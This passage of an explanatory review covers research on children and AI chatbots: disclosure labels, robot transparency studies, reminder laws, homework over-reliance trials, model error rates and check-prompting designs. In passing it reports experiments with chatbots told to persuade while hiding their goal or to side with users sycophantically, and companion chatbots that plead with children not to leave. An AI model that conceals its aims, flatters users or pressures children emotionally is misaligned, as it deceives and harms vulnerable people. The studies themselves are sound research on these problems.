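All four assume that a child's trust or attachment rests at least partly on a mistake.

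### Labels that tell people what they already know

A label seems to change very little for adults who choose to talk to a chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a card and a permanent banner with an "AI-generated" label. A third saw the same label and also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its goal.

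Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a disclosure and by 13.1 points with the AI label. Among people who had read the instructions, it rose by only 6.3 points. Of those who saw the label, 98% remembered it, but at least 98% of every group, including the one without a label, knew they had been talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had decided in advance that an effect smaller than 3.7 points would be negligible, and their test ruled out a larger effect from the label.

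*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a second experiment, on personal advice. In it, 2,610 adults described a real conflict in their lives to a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take their side. A constantly displayed banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. A stronger banner, warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, slightly lowered trust but did not clearly make people less convinced that they had been right or more willing to make amends. The results do not rule out a small benefit, of up to about a fifth of a standard deviation. Neither banner changed how understood and cared for people felt.

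These participants were adults, but many children wouldn't learn much from a label either. Hardly any of the Scottish 8- to 11-year-olds Andries and Robertson questioned thought Alexa was human. A four-year-old with a talking toy could learn more from a label, although the toy would have to say it aloud because many four-year-olds can't read.

The British result suggests telling children what a system is for as well as what it is. If a companion app earns more when people chat for longer, the company could tell children that. None of these experiments tried this with children, and it might work less well than the disclosure in the political conversations. That disclosure revealed an order to conceal something, which would make most people suspicious, and the researchers did not test its parts separately. Telling children what a system is for also depends on the company being truthful about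 its aims.

### A label on news and a label on a speaker

Labels can matter more when people don't already know what they are looking at. Chen, Lai and colleagues (*See, trust, and interact*, 2026) tested labels in June 2025 on 60 students aged 15 to 18 at a high school in Henan, China. Each student looked at 12 social media items while a camera tracked their eyes. Six items showed an AI bot replying to somebody's post, and six were news posts with an AI-generated image. Half of the news stories were false.

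One group saw no labels, a second saw short ones such as "Image is AI-generated", and the third saw more detailed ones. On the news posts, the detailed labels included a request to "carefully discern". On the bots' replies, the extra detail appeared only when a student moved the cursor over the label.

The short label made students trust the bots more and want to interact with them more, but it lowered their trust in the news posts. The detailed label made them less willing to share the news and had no clear effect on their trust in the bots. Only 54 students gave usable questionnaires, about 18 per group, and the researchers compared many outcomes, so these results are only suggestive.

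Such a difference makes sense because a picture in a news post serves as evidence that something happened. If an AI generated a picture of a wildfire, the picture doesn't show what the fire looked like, and a reader has good reason to look for other evidence. A label identifying a speaker as a bot gives no comparable clue about any particular sentence. In one example, a bot responded to a remark about courage with a joke about fine dining, and students could judge the joke without knowing who wrote it. Some students saw the label on a bot as a sign of openness, although one complained that having "only robots" reply made the experience worse. But the bots were replying to other people, so the experiment doesn't show how a label affects a student's own conversation with a chatbot.

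Lower trust in news isn't necessarily better calibrated. An AI-generated picture can accompany a true story, and a student who then rejects the story has trusted it too little. Chen and colleagues found no direct statistical evidence that whether a story was true affected how much students trusted it. In the interviews, they noticed that students mistook unlabelled AI content for human work and doubted labelled content too much. A platform that labels only some AI content could encourage both mistakes.

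### Telling children that a robot cannot think or feel

Most children know that a robot is a machine, but they may not know what follows from this. In some early experiments, researchers told children how a robot worked, let them control it or introduced it as a machine, but the children still attributed feelings to it or treated it as a companion. In *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*, a study in the Netherlands, van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020) suspected that these explanations had not addressed children's beliefs about the robot's mind, because a child can believe both that people built a robot and that it has feelings. They therefore told children which mental abilities the robot lacked.

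The study involved 144 children aged 8 and 9 from six primary schools. Each child spent about 12 minutes with a Nao robot, which made small talk, played a guessing game, told a story and danced. The robot said the same things to every child, but an experimenter interrupted 14 times. With half of the children, she explained what robots lack. After Nao asked about the child's favourite colour, for instance, she said that "machines don't like or dislike anything". She also turned Nao to face the wrong way, and it carried on regardless. The other children heard equally long remarks about unrelated matters, such as fairy tales. The experimenter explained the robot's limits because a robot that described its own lack of self-awareness would seem self-aware.

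Another researcher then interviewed the children, who answered on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Rating | Heard unrelated remarks | Heard what robots lack |
|---|---|---|
| Nao thinks, chooses and has emotions | 3.53 | 1.60 |
| Nao is alive | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| Nao is like me | 2.74 | 1.89 |
| Talking to Nao felt like talking to a person | 3.78 | 3.46 |
| Trust | 4.33 | 3.89 |
| Closeness | 3.89 | 3.75 |

All the differences except the one for closeness were statistically significant. The largest was on whether Nao could think for itself, which partly measures whether the children had been listening, because the experimenter had told them that robots can't think on their own. The children also placed Nao on a nine-point line between a picture of two people and a picture of a machine. On this more general question, the average moved only from 5.03 to 6.00, so even the children who had heard all the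 explanations put Nao near the middle.

Van Straten and colleagues measured trust by asking whether Nao was honest and could keep a secret, so their results don't show whether the children would have doubted its answers. Trust remained fairly high, although the researchers suggest that some children may have thought Nao was withholding what the experimenter had told them, since it never mentioned its own limits.

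The conclusion that closeness was unaffected is too firm. The averages and their spread give a 95% confidence interval from a rise of about 0.1 points to a fall of nearly 0.4, which would be about as large as the fall in trust. A larger experiment, *Transparent robots* (2023), did find a fall in closeness. In it, 276 children aged 8 to 10 met a robot that either told them it was a machine and lacked human abilities or did not. Those who were told felt less close to the robot and trusted it less, and a statistical analysis linked both effects to their attributing fewer human traits to it.

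In another experiment, with 168 children aged 7 to 10, Van Straten, Peter and Kühne varied whether the robot described itself and whether children could see that a person was controlling it. Seeing the person control the robot made it seem less autonomous and less human, but neither kind of openness changed how close children felt to the robot or how much they trusted it. Telling children what a machine lacks can reduce their closeness to it, but the effect is probably modest and may depend on the wording.

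These children had only just met the robot, so the experiments can't show how the same words would affect a friendship of several months. Some of the demonstrations also wouldn't work with a modern chatbot. In the 2020 experiment, the experimenter asked the child to answer "pizza" to a question about fries and pancakes, and Nao couldn't respond properly because its computer held no sentence about pizza. A language model would respond properly. An adult who told a child that a chatbot can only repeat sentences stored in its computer would be wrong, and the child could find this out within a minute.

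### Why knowing need not change the response

The children who heard that Nao felt nothing still rated their closeness to it at 3.75 out of 5, on questions such as whether it was a friend. This needn't be a contradiction, because a child can love a stuffed rabbit without thinking it is a person. Van Straten and colleagues point out that children of this age also feel close to television characters and animals, and that imaginary companions and treasured objects still matter to them.

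Conversation makes a social response even easier. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* explains that people use the same mental channel to chat with a machine as with a person. A girl who has just read "You are chatting with an AI" still has to treat the next message as a reply to what she typed in order to follow it. Once she does, she may feel embarrassed, grateful or relieved out of habit, without considering what produced the words. The label corrects what she would say about the chatbot if asked, but these reactions may not depend on that opinion.

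Children can take some kinds of comfort from a chatbot without believing it has a mind. "Your friends may not have seen your message yet" can calm a 13-year-old because it is plausible, whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), which draws on users' own accounts, describes people who found these conversations emotionally significant even though they knew they were artificial. These users have no factual mistake for a label to correct, but they may still come to rely on the chatbot too much.

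Other reactions do depend on a belief, and disclosure is more likely to change those. A child who stays up late so that a companion won't be lonely believes it needs company. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which examines teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, advises designers to keep chatbots from expressing jealousy, neediness or distress when users leave. This is a more direct remedy than a notice that the chatbot is an AI. If a chatbot writes "Please don't go, I'll be all alone" beneath such a notice, the company is giving the child conflicting messages, and the plea is more vivid than the notice.

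### The case against repeated reminders

Repeated disclosures might help users remember during a long conversation that they are talking to a chatbot, and some laws now require them. New York's, for example, requires companion chatbots to remind users at least every three hours. In a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that such reminders may not reduce attachment and may distress people who are already isolated. They set out their reasoning in the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, and Campos-Castillo explains it further in an interview with Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*.

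Part of the argument rests on existing research. Several studies have found that people with strong attachments to chatbots know that the chatbots are not human. Decades of research on relationships show that confiding in someone tends to increase closeness, and there is evidence that people confide in chatbots because they expect no judgment or gossip. Researchers have described a "bittersweet paradox", in which users draw support from a companion chatbot but are sad that it is artificial.

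The rest is inference about what reminders would do. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo suggest that a reminder could lead users to confide more, and so become more attached, by stressing that nobody is there to judge them. They also fear that it could make a lonely person feel lonelier. They worry most that a vulnerable user might think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot in its own reality. One young person who died by suicide had expressed such a wish in a final message. Campos-Castillo also mentions press coverage of two teenagers who regularly talked to chatbots before they died. Both had repeatedly written "I will shift", a phrase from an online community interested in moving to alternate realities. Campos-Castillo says it is unclear whether that interest led to risky chatbot use or whether other distress caused both. These cases call for great care, but they don't show that a reminder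 harmed anyone.

It is also hard to argue both that reminders fail because users already know the chatbot isn't human and that reminders could lead those users to confide more. Repeating a known fact gives them no new reason to confide. The prediction of distress is compatible with users already knowing, because a teenager may know that a companion is software and still find it painful to be reminded on a bad evening. But a reminder that can cause such pain might also weaken an attachment, so the size and direction of the effect remain open.

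The studies of attached users also can't show that knowing a companion is a program has no effect. They leave out people who tried one, kept thinking of it as a program and lost interest. The users who remain may be those this knowledge affects least.

The best reply to Laestadius and Campos-Castillo comes from experiments in which knowledge did affect closeness. The robot's statements in the 2023 experiment are one example. In another, *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 participants exchanged personal questions and answers online with a partner whose replies came from either a person or a language model. In emotional conversations, the model created more closeness than people did, but only when the researchers labelled it as human. Some evidence also contradicts the idea that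 people confide more in something they know isn't human. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* reports on a small study in which introducing a chatbot as human increased disclosure even among people who knew the introduction was false.

This reply shows that believing one is talking to a person can increase closeness, but not that repeating the truth helps someone who has known it for months. The two experiments with banners come closer to testing a reminder, because the message stayed on the screen throughout. Their results support the doubt that reminders help, at least for adults in a single conversation. Neither experiment tested a message that interrupts a conversation or followed lonely users to see whether they became less attached or more distressed.

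A better test would follow regular users for several weeks and compare a reminder, an equally long interruption that doesn't mention AI, and no interruption. If the first two worked equally well, the pause would explain the benefit, and the company could drop the statement about AI. Researchers would need to watch closely for distress, especially if the users were teenagers.

Designers get conflicting advice about when to show reminders. Tech Policy Press' *Why simple bot transparency won't protect users from AI companion* suggests that lawmakers consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations, but Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders could do the most harm in those conversations. A cautious design would make the facts clear early, while the child is calm. If a child later says that nobody cares about them, the urgent task is to connect them with a person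 who can help, and a reminder doesn't do that.

### Answering "Are you real?"

When a chatbot answers a child's question about what it is, the child gets the information when they want it, without an interruption. Tech Policy Press argues that companion chatbots should answer questions about their nature and limitations truthfully. This matters most in role-play, where a chatbot that stays in character as a pirate or a pretend boyfriend will say yes if a child asks whether it is real. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that chatbots in role-play could also break character periodically to remind users that they are talking to an AI.

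However, an eight-year-old who asks whether a chatbot is "real" may want to know whether somebody is typing, whether the pirate exists, whether the chatbot is alive or whether it truly likes her. "I'm an AI" answers only the first question clearly. A fuller answer might be: "No, I'm a computer program, and nobody is typing these messages. The pirate is a made-up character. What made you wonder?" This is true whatever one thinks about machine consciousness, and the final question lets the child explain what she meant.

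A system that explains itself in the first person can seem self-aware, so van Straten and colleagues had an experimenter give the explanations in 2020. The later experiment suggests that this is a small problem in practice, since children attributed fewer human traits to a robot that described its own limits. But that robot volunteered the information, and a chatbot that waits for a question won't correct a child who is so sure it is her friend that she doesn't think to ask.

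### Teaching children how the system works

A lesson can explain much more than a label can, such as why a chatbot may be wrong. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. The workshop explained how language models generate text and why fluent answers can be incomplete or incorrect. The pupils, mostly aged 13 to 15, then practised predicting whether a prompt would work, judging the reply and improving the prompt.

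Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot's help, as did pupils from classes that had not attended. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Without telling the pupils, the researchers had left important information out of half of these prompts, so that the chatbot would probably give a poor answer. The final sample had 76 pupils from the workshop and 40 others:

| Behaviour | Workshop | No workshop |
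|---|---|---|
| Accepted a good prompt | 74% | 79% |
| Accepted a poor prompt | 52% | 67% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using a poor prompt | 59% | 28% |

The pupils who had attended the workshop were also better at telling which of the chatbot's answers were correct, and their own final answers were modestly better. This is encouraging evidence that their trust was better calibrated. The figures for accepting prompts are less conclusive than they look, because the gap between how often pupils accepted good and poor prompts was not clearly larger in the workshop group. The workshop may have made pupils somewhat more reluctant to accept any prompt, good or poor.

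The researchers assigned whole classes rather than individual pupils, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The workshop also combined an explanation with practice. The experiment can't separate their effects, and practice may account for most of the effect. In the remote-control experiment, children who saw a person controlling the robot found it less human but showed no drop in trust. The campers who built chatbots in Ozturk and colleagues' study learned about AI errors but still preferred a confident tone. Ibrahim and colleagues' paper on warning labels cites a study by Puppart and Aru in which a short AI literacy lesson did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations.

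Classroom lessons also compete with what children hear elsewhere. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that short videos presenting language models as machines or as companions could shape people's beliefs about the models. A child may see many more advertisements for an AI friend than lessons about language models.

Trust ratings are a poor way to judge whether a lesson has worked. The French pupils completed a questionnaire about AI, including questions on trust, before they started the problems. Their scores did not reliably predict how carefully they used the chatbot or how well they did. A teacher would learn more by giving pupils a poor answer and watching whether they question it.

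## How children over-rely on AI answers, and designs that make them check

A child who doesn't question a chatbot's wrong answer may believe something false. A correct answer can also harm a child who needed to practise working it out. Both are forms of over-reliance, but they need different remedies. As chatbots become more accurate, they give children fewer wrong answers but make copying more tempting.

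### From the question to what the child does next

Suppose a nine-year-old photographs a worksheet and asks a chatbot how many keys are in the picture. The keys overlap, and the chatbot answers 11 when there are 12. She will probably notice the mistake if she counts the keys herself, but if she just writes down 11, she may never find out unless a teacher corrects it.

Suppose a 16-year-old asks a chatbot for the equation of the line that passes through the point (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The chatbot correctly answers 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and he copies it and goes on to the next problem. He hasn't had to remember that parallel lines have the same slope or work out the new constant, so he is stuck when he gets a different line on an exam.

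The girl needed to compare the answer with something else before accepting it. Comparing would not have helped the boy, because his answer would have matched whatever he checked it against. He needed to do some of the work himself, either before he saw the solution or afterwards on a similar problem.

### A mathematics trial with and without hints

The line problem comes from a randomised trial at a large Turkish high school, which Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) describe in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. In autumn 2023, nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's maths curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat a closed-book exam with very similar problems. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice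 period:

- **No chatbot.** Pupils used their notes and textbook.
- **GPT Base.** Pupils also had a laptop with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, running on the model GPT-4.
- **GPT Tutor.** Pupils had a chatbot running on the same model, but with instructions to give hints and never the full solution. The instructions included the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

On the line problem, GPT Tutor was instructed to ask pupils for their work so far before helping. If they had not started, it would ask what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If they thought the slope was 2, it would warn them that the equation was not yet in the form that shows the slope.

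These are the average scores out of 100, calculated by adding the estimated effect of each chatbot to the average for pupils without one:

| Condition | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

Compared with pupils who had no chatbot, those with GPT Base did 48% better in practice and 17% worse in the exam. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but made almost no difference in the exam. Its hints seem to have prevented the loss seen with GPT Base. Pupils with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam. Teachers couldn't have relied on practice marks or pupils' own sense of progress to choose between the chatbots.

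In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper on the trial, Bastani and colleagues report asking GPT Base for the answer to each of 57 practice problems ten times. It was right only 51% of the time, and pupils carried its mistakes into their own work. The researchers estimate that GPT Base raised practice scores by 36 points on problems it always solved, but lowered them by 9 points on problems where its reasoning was always wrong. Arithmetic errors lowered scores about as much as faulty reasoning did, though pupils should have found the arithmetic errors easier to spot.

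This suggests that many pupils copied without reading closely, and the chat records support this. With GPT Base, pupils most often just asked for the answer, while with GPT Tutor they sent more messages and increasingly tried their own answers.

The researchers also think copying is the main reason for the lower exam scores, because they found no clear sign that GPT Base's faulty reasoning on a practice problem hurt pupils on the matching exam problem. Their estimates suggest that pupils would have lost about 3.5 of the 5.4 exam points even if the chatbot had made no errors. But the 3.5-point estimate is so imprecise that the true figure could be zero, so the chatbot's mistakes may have contributed more.

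Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor had the correct solutions and gave hints, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two. A chatbot at home usually has no answer key, so it could give a misleading hint. The exam also came right after the practice, so it doesn't show what pupils remembered later.

### Newer models and ordinary homework

GPT-4 is a 2023 model, and current models would solve most of these problems. Pupils who copied from them would get more practice problems right but still skip the reasoning they needed for the exam.

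*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), a much larger study, suggests that this happens with ordinary homework. It used 30 months of records on 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in a Chinese county, where the share using generative AI rose from almost none to about 80%. It compared changes in pupils' results after they started using AI with changes among pupils who never used it. After six months of use, homework scores were 18% higher and an assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64, but scores in monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower.

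About four in five AI users finished their homework much faster than the fastest non-users, and this group accounted for most of the losses. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users had exam scores similar to theirs. Similarly, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), based on millions of interactions with a commercial learning platform, reports that generative AI reduced the time students spent on maths problems and how much they learned from them.

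Neither study assigned anyone to use AI. A pupil may start using it just as they lose interest in school, which would make AI's effect look larger than it is. The size of the Chinese estimate is another reason for caution, as the loss is about 0.7 standard deviations of scores within a single subject. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, cite a median effect of 0.10 across 747 trials of educational programmes.

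Contractor and Reyes's experiment shows that an ordinary chatbot can help people learn. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and allowed about half of them to use AI. On tests taken without AI, those who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later, although the later difference was not statistically significant. Most AI users asked for explanations. Those who only had the AI do the work submitted much better essays, but their advantage had disappeared when they wrote another essay without AI a week later. This comparison is weak because fewer than ten students worked that way, and they had chosen to do so.

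The experiment gave everyone the same amount of time, and most students used all of it, but the Chinese pupils could stop as soon as they finished their homework. A chatbot may therefore help students who spend the saved time reading and hurt those who spend it on something else.

Some recent school trials test chatbots that guide pupils instead of giving answers. In late 2025, Google tested Gemini's Guided Learning mode with 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that classes asked to use it in half their maths lessons for eight weeks scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than classes with ordinary lessons (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49). Gemini gave a direct solution in 2.1% of its messages.

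Google was testing its own product, although an outside company developed and ran the maths tests. Teachers also planned each lesson, put pupils in pairs and led a discussion afterwards, so the gain can't be attributed to the chatbot alone. Pupils who were already good at maths benefited more. Because no class had a chatbot that gave answers freely, the trial can't show that hints were better than answers.

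Comparisons of AI with human tutors have had mixed results. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in which 165 British secondary pupils got help from either a human tutor or Google's LearnLM. Pupils who used LearnLM were 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve a new problem than those with a human tutor, but a human tutor had reviewed every LearnLM message before pupils saw it. *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*, from Cambridge University Press & Assessment, describes a newer study that found AI maths teaching largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Results also vary between products and age groups. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes one AI tutor that may have helped struggling middle schoolers and an AI assistant that lowered college students' grades.

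AI Hub for Education's November review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), covers 52 studies that can show cause and effect, up from 20 in March. Only five of the added studies tested tools for pupils in American schools. In the March review, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) considered tools with teaching safeguards more promising than general-purpose chatbots. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* announces a 2027 trial in up to 63 English schools that will test this directly. It will compare guided and standard modes of Copilot or Gemini with revision without AI, and pupils will take an unaided test one to two weeks later.

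### Twelve children and a partly wrong assistant

These trials measured what pupils learned, but not how a child decides whether to believe a particular suggestion. For *Do You Trust It... or Check It?*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) built a biology game in which an AI assistant gave partly wrong suggestions on purpose. Twelve children aged 8 to 10 took part. At each decision point:

1. The child read a card about the topic and made a first judgment.
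2. The assistant gave an incomplete or partly wrong suggestion.
3. The child chose to accept it, question it or look for more evidence.
4. A child who looked for evidence used clues in the game to correct the suggestion together with the assistant.

Everyone got the same suggestions, but the assistant had three styles. The partner-like version used encouraging lines such as "Let's take a look together". The tool-like version avoided emotional language and focused on the task. The third switched between these two styles according to a running "trust score".

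To calculate this score, the system first rates the child's latest behaviour:

S_t = a·Text_t + b·Choice_t + c·Behavior_t + d·Time_t

The four parts are what the child typed, which option the child chose, whether the child gave reasons or leaned on the AI, and how long the child took. The weights a, b, c and d add up to 1. The system then combines the new rating with the previous score:

T_t = λT_(t−1) + (1 − λ)S_t

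λ determines how much the previous score counts. Liu and colleagues don't give their values for λ or the weights, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, λ is 0.7 and the child's previous score is 0.8. The child asks for evidence, and this round gets a rating of 0.3. The new score is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65. Another round with the same rating would lower it to about 0.55. If λ were 0.2, the score would fall from 0.8 to 0.4 in a single round. A high λ keeps the assistant from changing its manner after every click, but also makes it slower to respond when a child really has changed.

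When the score suggests over-reliance, the assistant becomes more tool-like and offers more evidence. When it suggests too little reliance or engagement, the assistant becomes more encouraging. Counting accepted suggestions as over-reliance makes sense in the game, where accepting one is always at least partly a mistake. But an ordinary chatbot is usually right, so a child who accepted ten correct answers could be scored as over-reliant.

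All four children with the partner-like assistant questioned its suggestion. Of those with the tool-like assistant, two looked for evidence, one questioned its suggestion and two made no choice. With the switching version, one looked for evidence and one accepted the suggestion.

This suggests that friendliness doesn't always make children accept what they hear. In earlier experiments, preschoolers were more receptive to a responsive robot, and adolescents rated a warm chatbot as more trustworthy. But a child may also find it easier to contradict a friendly partner than an impersonal expert, so friendliness might raise general trust and still make it easier to object to a particular claim.

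However, children can question a suggestion without checking it. Of the five children across all the groups who questioned the assistant, three identified the conceptual mistake, one pointed to evidence in the game, and one disagreed without a clear reason. The game also made doubt easy by giving children relevant information in advance, prompting them to say what they thought, and then offering two ways to doubt the suggestion but only one way to accept it.

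The reported group sizes are also inconsistent. Liu and colleagues say they assigned four children to each version, but the results describe groups of four, five and two, with one session missing. The study is best seen as a demonstration of how to observe children checking an AI, not as evidence about which style works best.

### How often current models are wrong

Children outside such a game meet mistakes much less often. To measure how reliable current models are, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 of them 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The results for six of the models were:

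| Model | Failed on a single try | Failed on all of four tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 6.6% | 4.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.4% | 10.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 25.2% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31.3% | 16.4% |

Nearly all these failures were wrong answers, and the rest were mostly refusals or replies that ran out of space. The rates are probably higher than the models' general error rates on easy questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. But they ran each model at a high reasoning setting. Several did much worse with less reasoning, so a child using a fast setting might see more mistakes.

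About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, for example by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. This matters for children who photograph their homework, especially if it includes diagrams. When a model failed a question, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element about 40% of the time. Such answers look plausible, so a child is unlikely to notice the mistake without redoing the task. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. A child who asks about an event that never happened could therefore get a confident account of it.

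Asking the same question again is an easy way to check an answer, but it works less well with better models. GPT-6 Luna failed about 25% of single tries but only 15% of sets of four, so a second or third reply would often differ from a wrong first one. GPT-6.2 Astra nearly always repeated its mistakes, so a child who asked again after a wrong answer would probably get the same one and feel reassured.

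A child who checks one answer and finds it correct also learns little about whether the next will be. Kelly and colleagues wrote the questions in groups of four close variants, and a model that failed one variant was only slightly more likely to fail the others. A child who sees a chatbot correctly count the apples in one picture might reasonably expect it to count the pears in the next, but it could still get them wrong.

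Checking is hard to keep up when errors are rare, because most checks find nothing. Suppose checking an answer takes 30 seconds. With a chatbot that is wrong half the time, as GPT Base was, a pupil finds an average of one mistake per minute of checking. If 3% of answers are wrong, finding one takes about 33 checks, or nearly 17 minutes. If the pupil also misses half of the mistakes they check, finding one takes over half an hour, so it is understandable for a child to give up after 20 fruitless checks.

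### Designs that make children check

A chatbot could help children check answers more efficiently by telling them which ones are doubtful. In work by Li and colleagues, learners adopted fewer wrong answers when the AI expressed uncertainty, according to Ozturk and colleagues' study of children building their own chatbots. A full test must also count the right answers that learners rejected.

The warnings also have to appear where the model is wrong. Kelly and colleagues had another model look for expressions of doubt or alternative answers in wrong replies. Anthropic's models hedged in this way in 39% of the cases they got wrong, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. A second model repeated the labelling and found lower rates (26%, 10% and 6%) but the same order. Even at the highest rate, a child who doubted only the hedged answers would accept most of the wrong ones.

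Kelly and colleagues didn't label correct replies, so we can't tell from their data how often the models hedge when they are right. Even a low rate could matter. If a chatbot answered 950 of 1,000 questions correctly and hedged on 39% of its mistakes but only 4% of its right answers, it would hedge on about 20 wrong answers and 38 right ones. About two-thirds of its warnings would be false alarms, and a child might soon learn to ignore them.

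Showing sources gives the child something to compare the answer with. Liu and colleagues' game did this with cards and picture clues beside the conversation, and three of the children chose to look for evidence. But Liu and colleagues also note, from earlier research mostly on adults, that explanations can reduce over-reliance in some settings and create false certainty in others. A list of links may also create false certainty if a child takes it as proof and never opens one. The linked pages may be too hard for a nine-year-old to read. Links also don't help with the most common mistakes in Kelly and colleagues' test, because no website shows how many keys are in a photograph of a worksheet. The chatbot could instead mark each key it counted, so that the child could see the one it missed.

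Another option is to ask for the child's own answer first, which could reduce both kinds of over-reliance. The girl with the worksheet would have counted 12 keys before she saw the number 11, and the disagreement would have given her a reason to look again. The boy would have had to try the line problem before getting help. Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which steps that made people think first reduced over-reliance on an AI.

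There is little evidence about what this step does for children by itself. Every child in the biology game made a first judgment, so there was no comparison group without one. GPT Tutor also asked pupils to show their work before it would help, but it gave hints and had the correct solutions too. The step could also backfire if a child becomes attached to a wrong first guess.

Hints have the most evidence behind them, at least for learning. Contractor and Reyes compare six experiments that steered a random group of learners towards using an AI tool for help rather than for ready answers. In four, those learners scored higher on later tests, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. One of the four is the Turkish trial, where learners with GPT Tutor scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those with GPT Base, but no better than those with no chatbot. In one of the two exceptions, learners gained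 as much knowledge from ChatGPT as from a tutor designed to support them step by step.

Gökçe Şahin, in an article for the Technical University of Munich's Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence, recommends that chatbots start with hints, reduce their support as the child improves and state what they don't know. The advice follows from research on good teaching, but the article doesn't test it. The chatbot would also have to estimate what a child can do alone, which is difficult if the child's earlier answers came from another chatbot.

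Designers can also add a task between the answer and the next question. In one of the six experiments, Kreijkes and colleagues had pupils take notes on a reading task as well as use the AI, and these pupils scored 0.13 to 0.14 standard deviations higher on later tests. Note-taking makes pupils put the material into their own words, which clicking a button labelled "I have checked this" does not.

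Simply advising learners how to use AI has had mixed results. Written guidance raised later scores by 0.22 standard deviations in one experiment. In another, it led learners to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but did not improve their exam scores; pasting less helps only if learners think through the questions themselves.

### The cost of slowing children down

Every checking step takes time, and some will make children reject right answers. Suppose a child would otherwise accept every answer, and a prompt to check leads them to reject half of the wrong ones but also 5% of the right ones. If the chatbot is right half the time, then out of every 100 answers the child rejects 25 wrong ones and two or three right ones. If it is right 97% of the time, the child rejects one or two wrong answers and about five right ones.

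Rejecting a right answer does little harm if the child looks it up and finds that the chatbot was correct. It does more harm if the child goes back to a mistaken idea or gives up on the question. In Kelly and colleagues' test, people who tried the original version of each question without tools got 9% wrong, so someone who overrules one of the best models on a hunch will often be mistaken.

Designers of an accurate chatbot should prompt children to check its answers only where mistakes are likely or serious, such as when a photograph has overlapping objects or a child asks how much medicine to take. Prompts after every answer would mostly teach children to click past them.

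To protect learning, whether a chatbot gives the answer should depend on what the pupil is supposed to be practising, not on how accurate the chatbot is. The boy with the line problem should have worked on it even if the chatbot never made mistakes. But a pupil who needs one conversion factor for a physics problem may learn nothing useful from three hints about it. A teacher can specify what the pupil should be practising more easily than a company can guess it.

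A chatbot that withholds answers can also lose its users. In the Turkish trial, the hints did not drive pupils away, as they spent 13% more time with GPT Tutor than with GPT Base. But the laptops opened directly on the assigned chatbot, and staff watched to make sure nobody visited other websites. At home, a pupil tired of hints can paste the problem into a different chatbot and get the full solution within seconds.

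## How emotional dependence on a chatbot develops

A teenager who goes to a chatbot for comfort may come to want one particular character, with its own name and way of writing, whereas almost any chatbot will do for help with a maths problem. Some researchers and doctors think this preference develops gradually, through a cycle in which each conversation makes the next one more likely.

### The proposed cycle

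Imagine a 13-year-old who has just moved to a new town.

1. **A need for company.** Her old friends have stopped writing, and in the evening she wants to talk to somebody.
2. **An instant, agreeable reply.** A companion app answers within seconds and takes her side.
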